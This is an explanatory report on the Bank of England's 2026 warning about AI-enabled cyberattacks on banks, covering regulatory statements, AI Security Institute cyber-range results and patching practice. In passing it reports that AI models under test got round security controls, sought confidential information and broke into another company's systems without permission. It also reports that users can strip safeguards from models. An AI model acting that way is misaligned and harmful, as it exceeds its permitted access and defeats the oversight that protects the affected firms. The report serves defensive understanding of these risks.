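# AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks: the Bank of England's October 2026 warning and the planned G7 exercise

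## The Bank of England's warning and the terms needed to follow it

Banks depend on software, and nearly every large program contains flaws that an outsider could use to break in. Finding and exploiting these flaws has usually taken skilled people and a lot of time. An AI-enabled cyberattack is one in which an AI system searches a program for flaws, writes code to exploit them, or carries out the steps of the break-in. Criminals and hostile states attacked banks long before they had AI, but financial authorities now fear that AI will make attacks so quick and cheap that one of them will stop payments, or lock customers out of their accounts, at several large banks at once.

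In October 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told UK banks to plan for breaches, because attackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws faster. A bank that plans for a breach still tries to keep attackers out, but it also decides beforehand which systems it will cut off when one gets through, what it will restore first, and how customers will pay their bills in the meantime. Her remarks create no legal duty, but the Bank supervises the firms she was addressing, so they have reason to listen. The same month, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, agreed to rehearse AI-driven attacks on the financial system.

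Supervisors were privately making a similar point. Three people with knowledge of supervisors' thinking told Reuters that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank wanted banks to improve their recovery plans, because the supervisors worried that serious disruption could come sooner than they had previously feared (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Three US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A senior executive at a large European bank spoke of potentially major damage to banks and markets within six months. These accounts all come from unnamed people describing private conversations, and the six-month timeframe is only one executive's worry.

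### The authorities involved

The Bank of England, the UK's central bank, includes both the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The PRA supervises the soundness of individual banks and insurers, while the FPC looks across all of them for dangers that a supervisor of one firm could miss. Parliament created the FPC by amending the Bank of England Act 1998, and the change took effect on 1 April 2013, according to the record of the committee's July meeting (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says the FPC mainly identifies, monitors and acts to remove or reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to the financial system as a whole. The committee concerns itself with software because, as external member Liz Oakes explained at a banking summit in London, an outage can disrupt payments and leave a bank short of cash,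 and frightened customers can then make the shortage worse.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is separate from the Bank. It regulates how financial firms treat their customers and how markets operate. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, prepares the legislation under which both regulators work. The PRA and the FCA can write rules and punish firms that break them, but most of what UK authorities published about AI and cyberattacks in 2026 was guidance, which firms can depart from without breaking a rule.

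The regulators rely on two other public bodies for technical knowledge. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. It publishes advice and helps with serious incidents, but it does not regulate banks. Oakes cited its count of nationally significant incidents, which rose from 89 in 2024 to more than 200 in 2025. The count covers the whole country and does not separate out how much of the increase, if any, came from AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Bank relies on its results when it describes what the models can do.

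Banks and authorities meet in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank convenes so that the industry can prepare for disruption together.

The G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England, so warnings from the FSB and the Bank are not wholly independent evidence. The G7 has a Cyber Expert Group through which its members' financial authorities work on cyber risk and run cross-border exercises. Neither the FSB nor the G7 can give orders to a British bank, so they rely on what their members agree to do in their own countries.

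### A flaw, an exploit and a patch at one bank

Suppose a bank's staff log in from home through a remote-access program bought from a supplier. The program normally checks a password, but because one of the supplier's programmers made a mistake, it skips the check and lets in anyone who types an extremely long user name. That mistake is a *vulnerability*, or flaw: a weakness in software or its set-up that an attacker can use. It has done no harm yet, and it may go unnoticed for years.

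An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw. Here it could be a few lines of code that send the long user name and open a connection. A list of a thousand flaws is of little use to a criminal who cannot turn any of them into an exploit. If an attacker runs the code and gets into the bank's systems, the bank has suffered a *breach*. A breach may still do little harm. Here the intruder has reached only the remote-access server, and would need further flaws, or a stolen administrator's password, to reach the machines that hold accounts or send payments. Security specialists call using several vulnerabilities in turn *chaining*.

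The supplier's remedy is a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Patches have an awkward side effect: anyone can compare the program before and after the change, see what the supplier altered, and infer where the flaw was. The bank, for its part, will hesitate to install the patch at once, because a faulty update to the remote-access program could lock out its own staff. The *exposure window* is the time between the moment attackers can use a flaw and the moment the firm has fixed or shielded it. (Shielding might mean blocking very long user names at the edge of the network until the bank has tested the patch.)

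Suppose a supplier releases a patch on Monday morning, a skilled attacker needs until Thursday to build an exploit from it, and the bank finishes testing and installs the patch the following Monday. The window is four days. If an AI model can compare the patched and unpatched software and write the exploit by Monday evening, the window grows to almost a week, even though neither the bank's speed nor the software has changed. To restore the four-day window, the bank must finish by Friday. To eliminate it, the bank must install the patch on the day of release, with hardly any testing. If attackers find the flaw before the supplier does, the window opens before any patch exists.

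A *frontier AI model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the phrase refers to different models in a document from May 2026 than in one from November. The models are general in that companies build them to write, reason and program for ordinary customers. Skill at programming also makes them better at finding flaws in programs, whether the user wants to repair the flaws or use them to break in.

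### How the warning developed, April to November 2026

Breeden's October remarks came in the middle of a run of statements, which grew more specific about what banks should do.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 April | Andrew Bailey warns that a new model from Anthropic could pose major cyber risks |
| 22 April | CMORG says that the UK financial industry is "prepared" |
| 15 May | The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issue a joint statement on frontier AI |
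| 17 June | G7 leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks |
| 30 June | Breeden speaks at Sintra |
| 7 July | The Bank publishes its July *Financial Stability Report* |
| 31 August | The FSB publishes a letter to G20 ministers and governors |
| 30 September | The FPC comments on AI models that act autonomously |
| October | Breeden tells UK banks to plan for breaches; the G7 agrees to hold an exercise |
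| November | UK authorities publish non-binding practices; the Bank announces plans for its 2027 stress test |

The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic launched in April. Experts said its programming ability could offer new ways to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Bailey said on 14 April that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly (The Star, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). His most quoted remark was that Anthropic may have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". The "may" is important because he was speaking within days of the launch.

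Around the same time, Breeden wrote to the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that oversees the Treasury, the Bank and the regulators, about how the Bank tests the risks of AI. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the testing would focus on "herding", in which many trading programs react to the same event in the same way and deepen a fall in prices. Herding is a market risk unrelated to cyberattacks, which shows how far official attention later moved. The committee also complained that the Treasury had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud suppliers under the UK's regime for critical third parties before the end of 2026.

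The industry first responded to Mythos on 22 April, when CMORG met to discuss it and concluded that financial firms were prepared for such models and for the broader risks, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This was the sector's assessment of itself, and the Bank of England shared it. It is hard to reconcile with what the Bank endorsed three weeks later, unless "prepared" meant only that firms knew about the problem and had begun to work on it.

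### The joint statement of 15 May

On 15 May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement to regulated firms (Insurance Journal, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The FCA hosts the full text. The three authorities wrote that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models were already "exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They expected the risk to grow as more advanced models became available, and thought firms that had neglected basic security would become increasingly exposed. The statement gives no figures to support these judgements.

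They then set out what firms should do, under five headings.

Under *Governance and strategy*, boards and senior managers should understand the risks of frontier AI well enough to set direction, and spending should reflect the threat. The authorities singled out old systems that suppliers no longer support. These are a particular problem for banks because a flaw found after the supplier stops issuing patches may never be fixed. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.

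The next area in the statement is *vulnerabilities*. Since a model can find a large number of flaws across a firm's technology, the firm should be able to sort them by urgency and fix them faster, more often and in bulk, with automation where appropriate. The authorities add that firms should also limit the operational risks of fixing things at this pace. Under the statement, each firm decides how to balance speed against those risks.

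The authorities' guidance on *third parties* covers software and services that a bank gets from others, including open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Firms should know which outside programs, code libraries and services connect to their networks. They should also be ready to act when an outsider reports large numbers of flaws to them. In the hypothetical case above, a bank that keeps no list of these connections might not learn for days that the supplier's patch applied to it.

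*Protection* covers access controls and the security of networks and data. It aims to reduce what a hostile model can attack and to limit the damage if an attack succeeds. The authorities suggested that firms consider automated and AI-enabled defences, which could operate about as fast as the attacks.

*Response and recovery* is the shortest of the five parts of the May statement. Firms should be able to respond to and recover from disruption quickly, and should read the effective practices on cyber resilience that the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published in October 2025, before Mythos. Most of the statement's detail concerned finding flaws, fixing them and keeping attackers out. By October, response and recovery had become the main request, with Breeden telling banks to plan for breaches and supervisors pressing for better recovery plans.

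The May statement lays down no rule, so no firm can break it. At the foot of the page, the authorities explain that it is "not intended to introduce new expectations" and that it gathers and reinforces existing messages. In the body of the text they write more firmly that regulated firms "need to take action", in line with rules on operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from disruption to its services. Those rules are binding, and a bank that ignored the statement and then suffered a long outage would probably find it harder to persuade its supervisor that it had taken them seriously.

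### Breeden's speech at Sintra

On 17 June the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and asked the Cyber Expert Group to improve information sharing and identify best practices. Two weeks later Breeden gave her view at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks* reported the remarks from the panel on 30 June.

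The speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) discusses the use of agentic AI in trading, payments and cyberattacks. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions by themselves instead of answering one request at a time. Breeden called AI's new cyber capabilities her "most proximate" concern for financial stability. She said that the abilities of AI models had been growing exponentially and that the growth itself appeared to be speeding up. "We were surprised this Spring," she said, and she told central banks to prepare for further surprises. It is sensible to plan on this forecast, though it doesn't specify what the next surprise will be.

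She also urged good basic security but said it gives "only limited comfort". AI was uncovering many flaws, and banks, their technology suppliers, and the energy and telecoms networks on which both depend had to patch them quickly. Attackers could also work backwards from a released patch to the flaw it fixed. Keeping the best companies' models away from criminals would not help for long, because open-source models, which people can download and run themselves, might lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months, and users can break their safeguards.

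If some attacks are going to succeed, recovery matters as much as defence, and this connects the June speech with the October warning. Breeden said that firms must recover quickly from disruption, whether it came from an attack or from patching. As an example of the latter, she cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused widespread outages in 2024. She wanted authorities to "place higher likelihood on simultaneous multi-firm disruption", and she asked, without giving an answer, whether regulated firms needed stronger means of recovering their core systems.

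Breeden said in the speech that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones "may be needed". She was talking about AI agents that trade and shop, and she did not propose a new law on cyberattacks. Press coverage made her position sound more settled than it was. teiss, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that she had signalled for the first time the need for bespoke AI regulation.

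### From July to the autumn

The Bank published its *Financial Stability Report* on 7 July. According to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, the FPC found in the report that advances in frontier AI since December 2025 had increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses. The committee also endorsed the five areas of the May statement. These remained guidance, but now had the backing of the body responsible for the whole financial system. The Bank and the PRA were preparing a separate consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risk.

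At Sintra, Breeden described the task as maintaining cyber defenders' advantage, which assumes that they have one. The Bank was less confident in its report a week later, saying it was unclear whether better AI strengthened attackers or defenders, according to teiss. Both statements can be true, because defenders may be ahead today while the effect of the next models is still unknown. But a bank deciding how much to spend on recovery would be unwise to rely on Breeden's statement alone.

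After the report came out, Bailey wrote to Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee. In the letter, the Bank of England asked firms not to treat frontier AI as "a minor extension of the existing cyber threat" or assume that the risk would stay the same. It asked them to plan for a lasting increase in vulnerabilities and in the speed of patching. The Bank also described a danger that it had only hinted at in its May statement. If a firm changes its software faster than it can test the changes or undo the bad ones, patching can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

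In his FSB letter of 31 August, Bailey called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (reported in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

All these documents focused mainly on the danger of people using AI to attack. On 30 September the FPC added the danger of AI acting independently. It judged that the outlook for risks to the UK economy had worsened since July, according to Al Bayan's *«المركزي البريطاني»: قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على التصرف باستقلالية تزيد من المخاطر المالية* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa that drew on Britain's PA Media. The committee said that recent incidents during the testing of AI models had drawn attention to how fast the technology was developing and to the cyber and operational risks it brought, and that firms therefore had more need to prepare for attacks.

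The agency reported that models that companies had trained to work with some independence had behaved in unexpected ways, such as trying to reach confidential information on websites and getting round security controls. In the best-known case, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own during an exercise. A month earlier, at Sintra, Breeden had asked what would happen if models developed in ways that made them harder to evaluate and control.

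The two dangers overlap a good deal for a bank's security staff, who must shut an intruder out of the payment system whether a criminal sent it or a test went wrong, and can use the same barriers and backups in both cases. But police and governments can try to deter a criminal, and a criminal usually wants something, most often money, which gives investigators leads. Deterrence and motive are of little help with a model that has escaped from a test. Preventing such an escape is chiefly the responsibility of the company running the test, over which a bank has no control. This gives banks another reason to plan for a breach, although the incidents in the agency's report involved AI companies and websites, and none involved a bank's core systems.

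A reported hack on South Korean banks came to light in October. CrowdStrike said that a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in the attack, as Anand and colleagues noted. A person was clearly in charge of the attack.

In November, the PRA, the FCA and the Bank published a set of practices on AI and cyber risk, saying that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and an attack. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes the practices as non-binding and separate from the regulators' cyber consultation. Any new duties for banks would more probably come from the consultation. In its *Financial Stability Report* the same month, the Bank said it would include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 stress test of operational resilience, according to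 Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several simultaneous cyber incidents.

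## How AI speeds up finding and exploiting software flaws

The case for planning for breaches depends on the claim that AI lets attackers find and exploit software flaws faster. Tests of AI models strongly support this claim. There is less evidence from real attacks, although it grew during the autumn of 2026.

### The stages of an attack

The intruder in the earlier example had work to do both before and after getting in through the bank's remote-access program. An attacker first chooses a target, finds a flaw in software the target runs, and builds an exploit. Once inside, the attacker must move from the first machine to more valuable ones before stealing, encrypting or destroying anything that matters. Not every attack follows this sequence. Some attackers buy a stolen password and need no exploit, while others look for flaws again each time they reach a new machine.

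Finding a target was easy long before AI, because ordinary scanning programs can check the whole internet for machines that run a particular product. AI helps more with interpreting the results. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quoted the NCSC's warning about a forgotten digital key or an unprotected connection between programs. Such a mistake might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an attacker using AI can find it in minutes.

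AI probably saves the most effort in finding flaws, because someone has to read a huge amount of code, nearly all of it sound, and few people have the skill or patience. In his July letter to Dame Meg Hillier, Bailey (2026) cited Anthropic's claim that by 22 May it had used Mythos to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities (suspected flaws that someone still has to check) in open-source software. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for configuration mistakes. AISI found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that a government pilot called Project DROMOS found hundreds of potential security issues on live government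 systems, some of them critical.

Defenders ran all these searches with unrestricted access. Criminals can search open-source code just as freely, but they can see much less of how a particular bank has set up its systems.

Building an exploit used to require rare skill. Much of the work is trial and error, in which a programmer writes some code, runs it, works out why it failed and changes it. Bailey pointed out that a model's ability to use tools, recover from errors and complete long sequences of tasks is closely linked to its ability to find and exploit flaws. AI reduces the skill needed as well as the time, because a person who could not have written an exploit can ask a model for one, if the model's safeguards allow it.

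To move through the network, the intruder has to learn the layout of an unfamiliar system, collect passwords and permissions, and chain together weaknesses that may each look minor. This might take a human team days. AISI has tested this stage more directly than any other, and AI models have improved at it very quickly.

AI probably helps thieves least at the final stage. A thief who controls a bank's network still has to learn how that bank approves payments, send the money somewhere, and move it on before anybody recalls it. A model can process the bank's internal manuals quickly, but the thief still needs accounts to receive the money and a way to launder it. An attacker who only wants to cause damage has fewer obstacles, since deleting or encrypting data takes little skill once the attacker controls the machines. A central bank therefore has particular reason to worry about hostile states,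 which may want disruption more than money.

In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make "elements of" cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, but it did not claim that AI would transform every part of an attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its 2026 annual review, the agency thought AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

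### What the AI Security Institute measured

In May, the three UK authorities said that frontier models exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, but they gave no figures. AISI had published some figures in April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

That evaluation included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time. However, these are self-contained puzzles, and an attack on a company requires dozens of linked steps.

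AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from one machine to the next. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of its runs stalled before full takeover but well inside the network, where a real intruder could already do some harm.

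AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker who could pay for more tokens would presumably succeed more often.

Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which concerns the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model, tested a few weeks later, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, though with so few attempts, luck may explain some of the difference between the two models. The first completion of Cooling Tower came from an update to an existing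 model, so a supervisor who watches only for new launches could miss a similar jump.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts the argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated, in which sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The comparison suggests that Mythos was not unique, but it is a poor reason to doubt the ability itself, since two companies had now produced it. Bailey likewise wrote to Hillier that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind.

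#### The pace of improvement

AISI has tried to measure the rate of this progress. It estimated how long a human expert would take to complete each of a set of narrow tasks that involve finding and exploiting a weakness. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

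In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from just under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI could not establish by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep the scores comparable. The human times are also rough, because experts were timed on only a little over a third of the tasks and AISI relied on experts' estimates for the rest. But the trend does not depend on any single model that preceded Mythos, since leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0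 months. METR, a research non-profit, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months using its own general software tasks.

#### Zero Energy

On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC had reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path deliberately built in for models to find. It also follows many of the practices defenders recommend, so a model has to find mistakes its builders did not know they had made.

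Three OpenAI models attempted the Zero Energy cyber test. The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
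| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also reported that, for the first time in its ranges, the models ran experiments to test their guesses about the network and built or repaired tools when existing ones did not work. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations.

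### What the test networks lacked

The April and May results came from networks with no defensive software or security staff. AISI's ranges at that time gave the attacker access from the start, so the models did not have to choose a target or break in. Models were also not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

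This objection applies only partly to Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. But it too had no security team watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to get the same help from the public version.

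For a large bank, the missing security team matters more than the set-up error. Banks expect some intruders to get past the outer controls, and they employ people to notice unusual activity and cut it off. A model that acts conspicuously might fail quickly against such a team. But the team would have to be fast, because at the speed of the quickest Zero Energy run, an intruder who started at midnight would control the network before the day shift arrived. Nobody has published a test that shows whether a security team would stop such a model in time, but AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its future tests.

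### How the Financial Policy Committee read the evidence

In his letter of 9 July, Bailey explained how the Bank and its FPC interpreted the test results available that summer. He accepted that frontier AI had shown in testing environments that it could plan and carry out exploits by itself, but concluded only that malicious people could "in theory" use it to help them attack institutions.

Bailey said that success in a simulation did not by itself show that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets. Other evidence, he said, suggested that the most advanced models still struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding real-world conditions. They could be expensive to run at scale, which would hold back poorer attackers, and only trusted partners could use the most powerful versions. He added that the Bank could not assume these limits would last, because frontier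 models had already overcome constraints that once looked important.

Five months later, some of the limits look weaker. A model that succeeds in all 12 of its runs is reliable, at least on that network, and almost any criminal can afford $168, though that covers only the use of the model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards, but Bailey warned that such safeguards are not always dependable. His doubt about covert operation still stands, because a model cannot show that it can avoid detection if nobody is trying to detect it.

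The FPC used three indicative scenarios rather than a single forecast, because it thought the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how quickly firms got better at handling flaws, how the technology developed, and how soon malicious people got hold of frontier models. In all three scenarios, AI may greatly increase the number of flaws that firms have to assess and fix.

NCSC officials have described the balance between attackers and defenders differently. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Attackers can let an AI system act on its own and accept its mistakes, but autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough for a firm to rely on. In its annual review in November, the agency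 said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", since they own their systems and can change them, but that they would have to invest to realise this advantage. Chismon was talking about the short term, which a bank's current recovery plan has to cover.

### From disclosure to first exploitation

The *time to exploit* is the interval between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack that uses it. If a supplier announces a flaw on 1 March and the first known attack happens on 6 March, the time to exploit is five days. It can be negative if attackers discover the flaw before the supplier does. It differs from the exposure window, which also depends on how quickly a particular firm fixes or shields the flaw.

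Averages of this interval include only flaws for which investigators have found an attack. Attackers never use most flaws, so an average of five days does not mean that a typical flaw becomes dangerous within a week.

In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), the Google-owned security company Mandiant measured a closely related interval, counting from the release of the patch. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. AI is very unlikely to explain this fall, because no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025.

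The figures are a baseline from before Mythos and do not measure what the 2026 models have changed. According to Tech Monitor, the NCSC expected in May 2025 that AI would shorten the already brief interval. UK regulators said in November 2026 that this was happening. If the average was already down to about five days, AI can remove only a few more, but losing those days matters a great deal to a bank. A firm that tests an update over a weekend can cope with an interval of five days but not one of a few hours, however good its testing is.

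### What attackers have done so far

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. A rise is to be expected if AI makes flaws much easier to find, and the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

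That steady share is partly reassuring, because attackers did not start using every flaw that AI brought to light, and a bank that can identify the dangerous few has far fewer flaws to deal with than the total. But because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws doubled too. On these figures, attackers exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with 700 or fewer of those recorded in 2025. The 2026 estimate could rise as investigators discover attacks they have missed so far. It also does not measure how many organisations were harmed, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one firm or ten thousand.

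Martin wrote that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, it warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the discovery of flaws.

Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving *agentic offensive frameworks*, which are programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an attack. Security testers originally developed them for legitimate work, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Martin said one such framework was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

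The NCSC reported that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks was new, and that the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical one could not already obtain. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that future versions might be stealthier. It believed that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. In the Zero Energy results, by contrast, the strongest models worked out new routes through a network that experts had tried to secure. The attackers whom the NCSC observed seem to get their advantage from being able to persist at low cost, and the gap between what they do and what the best models can do is one reason officials are concerned about 2027.

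AI companies have had trouble of their own, since models under test have acted against outside systems without permission.

Oakes cited more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the UK. The exact count was 204, covering September 2024 to August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account of the NCSC's 2025 review. That period ended more than seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so models of that strength cannot have caused the rise in incidents.

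In the 12 months to May 2026, the agency managed over 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and could link about three quarters of them to hostile states, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*. Comparing this total with the earlier count of nationally significant incidents would be little help in judging whether attacks had become more common, because nationally significant incidents need not involve infrastructure and incidents at infrastructure companies may be fairly small.

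The agency thinks attackers will probably be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. It also considers it "highly likely" that by then someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure. The first threat is greatest for banks that still run unsupported systems, because attackers would not need to find new flaws.

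### The Binance theft

It can be hard to tell what AI contributed to an attack, as the largest case from the autumn shows. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). After an investigation that Futurism covered in November, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

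Security executive Ori Segal did not see the Binance hack as the kind of attack Breeden had warned about, although it involved a hijacked AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), he argued that the other steps had needed no AI and that the only new element was the hijacking of Binance's own tool.

The known details of the theft mostly support Segal. The attackers prepared for months, which does not suggest that AI had made them dramatically faster. Sham interviews work by deceiving people, and criminals could stage them before language models existed. The huge amount stolen is not evidence about the method. But Segal's argument shows only that the hackers could have managed without AI of their own, not that they did. They might have used a model to prepare the interviews or study Binance's systems, and an investigator looking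 at the victim's records could easily find no trace of it.

So the theft is weak evidence that AI speeds up attacks. It is better evidence that whoever takes control of a company's AI tool may also get the access to company systems that the tool needs to do useful work. In May the UK authorities suggested that banks consider AI-enabled defences, which would need deep access to a bank's systems to spot an intruder and shut off a machine. A bank that installs one has to plan for an attacker turning it against the bank.

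## Fixing flaws before attackers use them

A bank can do little about how fast attackers work, but it can fix its own flaws sooner. Installing a patch on one machine often takes minutes. Most of the delay comes from finding which machines need it, deciding how urgent it is, and checking that it will not break anything.

### One flaw's route through a bank

The remote-access program in the earlier example lets in anyone who types an extremely long user name. Its supplier announces the flaw and releases a patch on Monday morning.

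The bank doesn't have to find this flaw itself, because the supplier has already confirmed it. Discovery is harder when the bank's own staff use an AI model to search its systems. In September the FCA summarised what firms had told it about doing this. Some had found that a model without good information about their systems can produce many findings that are technically possible but hard to check. Even after experts had thrown out a substantial share, the genuine flaws that remained could put heavy pressure on the people who had to fix them. The summary creates no new rules or expectations. It also contains no figures, so it shows where firms feel the strain but not how severe it is.

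The bank must then find every system that contains the flaw. For example, it may run the program on 40 servers but overlook two that came with a smaller bank it bought years ago and were never added to its main list. Another supplier's product may contain the same faulty code under a different name. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter to those banks from the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, says that identifying technology, including outside software and open-source components, is key to deciding what to fix first.

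The next step is to rank the flaws. Flaws usually come with a severity score out of ten. *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes* (Krebs, 2026) describes a Windows flaw with a score of 9.8 that an attacker could exploit without any privileges or any action by the user. But such a score describes the flaw in general, and doesn't account for whether the bank's copy faces the internet, what other defences protect it, or which services would stop if an attacker used the flaw. A bank may therefore need to fix a flaw scored 6 on its remote-access server before one scored 9.8 on an isolated training computer.

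Firms also told the FCA that frontier models can chain several lower-rated flaws into an attack route that no single flaw's score would reveal. Several firms had therefore begun to rank flaws by the disruption a whole route could cause. This method is better but takes more work because a bank has to know how its systems connect before it can tell where a route leads.

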